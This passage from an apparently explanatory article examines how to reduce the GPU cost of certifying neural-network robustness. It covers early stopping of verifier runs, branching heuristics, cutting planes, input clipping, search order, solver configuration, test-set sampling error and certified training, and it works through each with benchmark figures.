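The last item matters because many papers on certified training choose their settings using test-set results. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on separate validation images instead, the CIFAR-10 fronts at 2/255 were worse for every method. A network tuned on the test set therefore has an advantage over one tuned without it, even with the same verifier and time limit.

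The most useful addition is a file with the result and running time for every image. With these files, a reader can apply the same time limit to two runs, compare them image by image, and see whether the number of proofs for one network or verifier was still rising when time ran out.

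## What cuts the cost without lowering the certified figure?

The biggest saving on a finished network comes from stopping runs early when they would time out anyway. In one study this cut running time by 64% on average and lost very few answers. Better search algorithms speed up proofs, but proofs often take only a small part of the total GPU time, so the total hardly changes unless the algorithm also settles images that used to time out. Certified training and sampling the test set can save even more, but certified training usually lowers standard accuracy and sampling makes the figure less precise.

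### Stopping hopeless runs early

In their 2025 paper, Kaulen and colleagues checked the state of each run every ten seconds, up to a limit of 600 seconds. For each checkpoint they trained a classifier, a random forest of 200 decision trees, to predict whether the run would finish in time. If the classifier predicts with more than 99% confidence that it won't, the verifier stops and returns "unknown". Otherwise the verifier runs for another ten seconds.

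Some of the classifier's features stay fixed during a run, such as the first lower bound, the number of unstable neurons, and how close the attack came to a counterexample. Others change as the search proceeds, including the number of subproblems, the share already proved, the current lower bound, and the depth of the tree. Suppose two runs both start with a lower bound of −0.5. After a minute, one has reached −0.05 and has few open subproblems. The other has reached −0.48, has 200,000 open subproblems, and is very unlikely to finish.

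For α,β-CROWN, the number of subproblems and the current lower bound were the most useful features. The number of unstable neurons helped little, perhaps because 600 seconds is too short to explore the whole tree anyway.

The table gives the results for α,β-CROWN. "Timeouts caught" is the share of unsolved instances still running after ten seconds that the classifier stopped early.

| Benchmark | Full run | With early stopping | Timeouts caught | Answers lost |
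|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | 51.73 h | 2.47 h | 99% | 1 of 193 |
| ViT | 41.86 h | 1.94 h | 98% | 0 of 251 |
| SRI ResNet A | 51.74 h | 3.86 h | 100% | 1 of 198 |
| Oval21 | 50.47 h | 7.57 h | 98% | 3 of 210 |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.73 h | 4.91 h | 99% | 1 of 361 |
| ResNet 2B | 15.16 h | 4.30 h | 98% | 0 of 619 |
| TinyImageNet | 14.63 h | 4.54 h | 99% | 0 of 421 |
| 8 100 | 41.32 h | 17.86 h | 99% | 1 of 767 |
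| Conv Big | 1.50 h | 1.01 h | 43% | 0 of 918 |
| 5 100 | 31.44 h | 21.97 h | 95% | 0 of 868 |
| Conv Small | 1.26 h | 1.00 h | 100% | 10 of 979 |

α,β-CROWN's total time fell from 326 to 71 GPU-hours, and it lost 17 of 5,785 answers. This 78% reduction is larger than the 64% that Kaulen and colleagues report because their figure is an average over three verifiers that weights every benchmark equally. VeriNet's time fell from 434 to 132 GPU-hours, and it lost 18 answers. Oval's fell from 313 to 39, and it lost six.

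The method does worst where it has few examples to learn from. On Conv Small, α,β-CROWN had left only one instance unsolved, so the classifiers had almost no timeouts to train on. They saved about a quarter of an hour but stopped ten runs that would have succeeded. Conv Small's 980 instances come from the first 1,000 test images, so if all ten answers were proofs, certified accuracy would fall by one percentage point. On Marabou, VeriNet solved very few instances after the first ten seconds, so the classifiers had few late successes to train on, and early stopping lost eight of its 176 answers.

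A shorter fixed limit might save as much time as early stopping but lose more solved instances. On Marabou, α,β-CROWN with early stopping spent an average of roughly 22 seconds on each unsolved instance, so a fixed limit of 22 seconds would have taken about the same time. Early stopping lost one solved instance, but a 22-second limit could have lost many of the 11 to 15 (depending on the tool) that took more than ten seconds to solve.

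Users can save more time by accepting less confident predictions. These are the totals for α,β-CROWN over all eleven benchmarks:

| Confidence needed to stop | GPU-hours | Answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| never stop early | 326 | 0 |
| 99% | 71 | 17 |
| 90% | 49 | 41 |
| 50% | 35 | 160 |

Most of the saving comes at the strictest setting. Going from 99% to 90% saves another 22 GPU-hours and loses 24 more answers, or about one GPU-hour saved per answer lost. Going from 90% to 50% saves only 14 more GPU-hours and loses another 119 answers.

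#### What the savings leave out

Training the classifiers takes a fraction of a second, but collecting their training data requires running the verifier on many instances with the full time limit. Kaulen and colleagues trained a separate set of classifiers for each benchmark and verifier. They used five-fold cross-validation, so the classifiers for each fifth of the instances were trained on full runs from the other four fifths. They then simulated early stopping on the recorded runs, so the 71 hours don't include the 326 hours of full runs that produced the data.

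The method would still save a lot of GPU time on a large test set. For ResNet 2B, the full CIFAR-10 test set would take about 152 GPU-hours without it. If a researcher ran the first 1,000 images to the full time limit, trained the classifiers on them, and used early stopping for the other 9,000, the total would be about 54 GPU-hours, assuming the saving carries over.

Kaulen and colleagues also tried to predict the running time itself after the first ten seconds. This worked well on the two fully connected networks, where predicted and actual running times had rank correlations of 0.95 and 0.93 for α,β-CROWN, but they judged it too unreliable elsewhere to be useful.

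Early stopping can't create a false certificate, because the only answer it adds is "unknown". A bad prediction may lose a proof, which lowers certified accuracy, or a counterexample, which leaves the upper bound higher than it could have been. Anyone who uses early stopping should report it along with the time limit, since a full run might have certified a few more images.

### Choosing better splits

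Early stopping reduces the time spent on unsolved images. Most other research tries to settle images faster, often by making the search tree smaller.

In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) spend more time choosing the first few splits, where a bad choice does the most damage. FSB, the standard rule in α,β-CROWN, looks only one split ahead. Lookahead tries two levels of splits for 15 candidates, picks the best one, and switches to FSB after five rounds.

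The score favours splits that make progress on both sides, since a proof has to close both. In the version for Marabou, a CPU-based verifier, a split that settles the state of a neurons in one branch and b in the other gets the score

a × b / (a + b + 1)

A split that settles nine neurons on one side and one on the other scores about 0.8, while a split that settles five on each side scores about 2.3.

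The paper's headline gain of 57% more solved instances comes from Marabou on a single benchmark, where it solved 47 of 235 instances, up from 30. With other lookahead settings, it solved between 36 and 47. On four sets of MNIST networks, the number of instances solved with the two older branching rules changed by between −3 and +11 out of 500.

Lookahead raised the number of instances α,β-CROWN solved from 617 to 619 out of 1,072. It also reduced the average time for proofs that needed branch and bound by 16% to 22% on the four networks where α,β-CROWN solved the same number of these with and without lookahead.

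Using lookahead instead of FSB would reduce the GPU time for the whole experiment by just over 1%. The time limits ranged from 200 to 450 seconds, and if every unsolved instance ran to its limit, the total was about 43.1 GPU-hours with FSB and 42.5 with lookahead. The saving is small because the solved instances took less than three of those hours.

### Learning from closed branches

An algorithm reduces total GPU time more if it turns timeouts into proofs. BICCOS does this with cutting planes that it infers from closed branches. Zhou and colleagues strengthen these cutting planes by repeatedly dropping the least useful splits.

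BICCOS can also merge cuts. Suppose that zᵢ is 1 if neuron i is on and 0 if it is off, and that the search has found

z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1  
z₁ − z₂ ≤ 0

Adding the two gives 2z₁ ≤ 1. Since z₁ is either 0 or 1, it must be 0, so neuron 1 is off in any counterexample.

These inferred cuts account for most of the gain on CNN-B-Adv, the CIFAR-10 network that improved most, raising certified accuracy from 47.5% to 52.0%. Growing several small trees before the main search added half a percentage point, and the automatic version, which can also use cuts from a mixed-integer solver, reached 54.5%.

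BICCOS also helps on networks with 14 to 32 million parameters, which are too large for the mixed-integer solver. On the competition's 200 CIFAR-100 instances, it raised the number of proofs from 119 to 125 and cut the average time per proof from 15.5 to 12.7 seconds. On TinyImageNet, proofs rose from 135 to 140 and the average time fell from 28.9 to 13.9 seconds.

### Clipping the input region

Each split also narrows the set of inputs the verifier has to consider. If a branch assumes that a neuron is off, the verifier can exclude images that would turn it on from that branch. Most verifiers make little use of this because recomputing the bounds l and u of every hidden neuron for each subproblem takes too long. They compute these bounds once and keep them for the whole search.

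The method in Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, updates the bounds without another full pass through the network. Take two inputs x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1, and suppose that a split implies x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1. Another neuron in the network has the input

z = 2x₁ + x₂ + 0.5

Over the original square, z ranges from −2.5 to 3.5, so the neuron is unstable.

**Relaxed clipping** shrinks the square. Since x₂ is at least −1, x₁ can be at most 0, and by the same reasoning x₂ can be at most 0. The upper bound on z falls from 3.5 to 0.5. The neuron is still unstable, but its triangle relaxation is much smaller. The verifier needs to shrink the region only once per subproblem, and the smaller region can tighten the bounds on every hidden neuron.

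**Complete clipping** applies the constraint directly to each neuron it selects. It attaches a multiplier β ≥ 0 to the constraint, much as β-CROWN does for splits, and obtains the upper bound

|2 − β| + |1 − β| + 0.5 − β

This is 3.5 at β = 0, 0.5 at β = 1 and −0.5 at β = 2, then rises. The best bound is −0.5, so the neuron is always off in this branch and needs no split. The formula changes slope only at β = 1 and β = 2, so the verifier can find the minimum by sorting these points, without a linear programming solver. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. In a test, this took 0.0028 seconds per round, compared with 2.47 for the commercial solver Gurobi, with similar accuracy.

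These are the numbers of proofs on the two large image benchmarks, each with 200 instances:

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | β-CROWN with clipping | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 126 | 121 | 131 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet | 135 | 140 | 138 | 144 | 157 |

Clipping and inferred cuts work well together, but part of the gain is within the variation between experiments. BICCOS completed 121 and 138 proofs in the rerun, compared with 125 and 140 in its own paper. On CNN-B-Adv, it certified 51.0% in the rerun, down from 54.5%. That 3.5-point drop is seven times the half-point gain from adding clipping to BICCOS on that network.

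The paper's largest reduction in subproblems was 96%, on a control systems benchmark. The number fell from 142 million to 5.3 million, but the time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds because each subproblem took about 20 times as long. On another benchmark, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but raised the total time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. Relaxed clipping was faster than no clipping on both benchmarks.

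### Getting the same bounds with less work

A verifier can also compute each bound faster without changing the search. In *Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues noticed that the backward pass for a hidden neuron can often stop partway.

One method substitutes rougher bounds that it has already computed into the calculation at an intermediate layer. If the result shows that a neuron is stable, meaning always on or always off, the method drops that neuron from the remaining calculation. The final bounds on the output are no looser, because a stable ReLU is linear and the verifier doesn't need its exact range.

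The method first estimates whether the check will save more time than it takes. On ResNet18, a network with 11.7 million parameters, single bounding passes took 38% less time for small changes in brightness. In complete runs with the verifier Venus, the largest saving was about a quarter, from 9,243 to 6,915 seconds. For larger perturbations, which leave more neurons unstable, the saving mostly disappeared.

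These experiments used brightness changes and bias fields, which alter a whole image by varying a few numbers. The check needs more computation as the number of inputs that can vary grows, and per-pixel perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image can vary 3,072 inputs. The computational savings are therefore likely to be much smaller for the local robustness properties used in most certified-accuracy figures.

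### Why does searching suspicious branches first help refutation more than proof?

Suppose a search tree has 1,000 branches left and only one contains a counterexample. A verifier that visits them in random order will search about 500 on average before finding it, while one that guesses well where to look could find it almost at once. If no branch contains a counterexample, the verifier has to close all 1,000 to prove it, whatever the order.

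ABONN, from Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, uses two signs to estimate which branches are likely to contain a counterexample. A branch scores higher if its lower bound is very negative, or if the bound is still negative after many splits, when little approximation error remains. ABONN weights the two signs equally by default, and it spends some time on lower-scoring branches in case the scores are wrong.

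ABONN solved 397 of 552 MNIST and CIFAR-10 problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds, while the same verifier with a breadth-first search solved 230. The gain came entirely from the three CIFAR-10 networks. On the two MNIST networks, ABONN solved slightly fewer problems than the breadth-first version.

Fukuda and colleagues also separated the true properties from the false ones for two of the networks. On the MNIST network, ABONN was faster for false properties and about the same for true ones. On the CIFAR-10 network it was faster for both, which surprised them. They suspect the new order also led the verifier to choose better splits.

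ABONN also solved more problems than α,β-CROWN, 397 against 249, but the experiments ran on a machine with eight CPU cores and apparently no GPU. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how α,β-CROWN performs on GPUs, which it was designed to use.

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea further in a tool called Oliva. One version always takes the most suspicious branch, while the other uses simulated annealing, which explores widely at first and becomes more selective over time. Zhang and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 25 times on MNIST and up to 80 times on CIFAR-10, and found the method particularly efficient on false properties.

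For a test set, a better search order mainly lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy, because the verifier finds counterexamples it would otherwise miss before the time limit. It can also save GPU time, because the verifier stops on those images when it finds a counterexample. Certified accuracy rises only if the new order also helps the verifier complete more proofs within the limit, as it apparently did on ABONN's CIFAR-10 network.

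### Letting a program choose the settings

MILP solvers have many settings that affect speed but not correctness, and the defaults are meant for general use. König's doctoral thesis applies automated configuration to build portfolios of solver settings for MIPVerify and Venus. In automated configuration, a program tries settings on training instances and keeps those that work best. Average CPU time fell by factors of up to 4.7 for MIPVerify and 10.3 for Venus.

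A portfolio helps because different settings are faster on different images. If setting A takes 10 seconds on half of the images and 1,000 on the rest, and setting B does the reverse, either one alone averages 505 seconds per image. Running both in parallel and stopping when one finishes uses 20 seconds of processor time per image.

As with early stopping, the tuning takes computation, so it saves computation overall only if the researcher has many similar images or networks to verify afterwards.

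### How much precision does a sample lose?

Running the verifier on 1,000 random images instead of all 10,000 saves about 90% of the GPU time. We can estimate the certified share of the full test set from the share in the sample, with an error we can calculate.

If the verifier certifies 600 of the 1,000 images, the standard error is 1.55 percentage points, by the formula given earlier. The estimate is approximately normally distributed, and a normal variable falls within 1.96 standard errors of its mean 95% of the time. The 95% interval is therefore

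60% ± 1.96 × 1.55 = 60% ± 3.0

or about 57% to 63%. The interval is slightly narrower, ±2.9 points, if the aim is only to estimate the figure for the 10,000 images in the test set, because the sample already covers a tenth of them.

Drawing a larger sample doesn't reduce the share of timeouts. Compare the two CNN-7 networks for CIFAR-10 from the 60,000-image run described earlier:

- At ε = 2/255, 6.58% of the images timed out, so a sample of 1,000 would put the true robust accuracy between roughly 63% and 75%. Slightly more than half of that width comes from timeouts.
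- At 8/255, only 1.34% timed out. Sampling error is then much larger than anything a longer time limit could resolve, so it would be better to use the GPU time on more images.

Running the full test set with a shorter time limit can be a better use of the same GPU time than running a sample with the full limit. In the 2026 comparison by Kaulen and colleagues, certifying an MTL-IBP network at 2/255 took an average of about 21 GPU-hours with a limit of 100 seconds. With the full limit of 1,000 seconds, the same GPU time would cover about 1,600 images, with a sampling error of ±2.2 points. Running the full set leaves no sampling error for this test set, but the 100-second limit misses every proof that takes longer.

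Sampling only the difficult images is even more efficient. Suppose an attack and a quick bound settle 8,000 of the 10,000 images, including those the network misclassifies. The researcher then runs the complete verifier on a random 500 of the other 2,000, a quarter of the runs needed to check them all. The 95% margin of error for those 2,000 images is at most about ±4.4 points, which occurs if the verifier certifies half the sample. Because these images make up a fifth of the test set, the margin of error on the overall figure is less than ±0.9 points.

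When two verifiers run on the same sample of 1,000 images, the margin of error on the difference between their certified figures is smaller than the ±3 points on each figure. If the first verifier certifies 20 images that the second misses, and the second certifies five that the first misses, the first leads by 1.5 points. The margin on that lead is about ±1 point, because only the 25 images on which they differ contribute to it.

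Verifying a sample of the test set gives an estimate of the certified figure, while a full run gives a proof for every certified image. Researchers who only want to compare training methods may not need those proofs. The sample must be random, though, rather than the first images in the dataset.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Certified training moves part of the computation from verification to training because it leaves fewer unstable ReLUs. In Tjeng and colleagues' comparison of two MNIST networks with the same architecture, certified training left 121 unstable ReLUs per image instead of 546. Over a test set of 10,000 images, that saves about 15 days on their eight CPUs.

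The extra work in training is usually small compared with the work of certification. In the 2026 comparison, each training run in the search for MTL-IBP settings at 2/255 took 47 minutes on average, assuming the search used its full budget, while certifying one of the finished networks took 132 hours. Training also happens only once per network, and the savings in verification apply again whenever someone verifies new images.

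Even partial use of certified training seems to help on large networks. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks in the early-stopping experiments were trained with both an attack-based loss and CROWN-IBP to make them easier to verify. α,β-CROWN solved 72% and 84% of their instances, compared with 40% for ResNet A, a CIFAR-10 network trained only on attacks. The datasets, radii and selection rules differed, so this is only weak evidence that the training helped.

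The newest certified networks can still be slow to verify, because researchers usually aim for high accuracy rather than short verification times. Heavy use of IBP in training makes a network quick to verify but less accurate. With a strong verifier, researchers can reduce the weight of the IBP loss, let more neurons stay unstable, and leave the rest of the verification to branch and bound. Mao and colleagues' MTL-IBP network at 2/255, for example, certified more images than their IBP network but also left more undecided. Larger networks also take longer to verify, as the many timeouts on the wide CNN-7 showed.

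Even with faster verifiers, the GPU-hours per test set could therefore stay the same or rise in the long run if researchers respond to each improvement by training networks that are more accurate and harder to verify. The newer CNN-7 for 2/255 fits this pattern. It is more accurate than Mao and colleagues' MTL-IBP network and had twice as many timeouts, although the two counts come from different verifiers.
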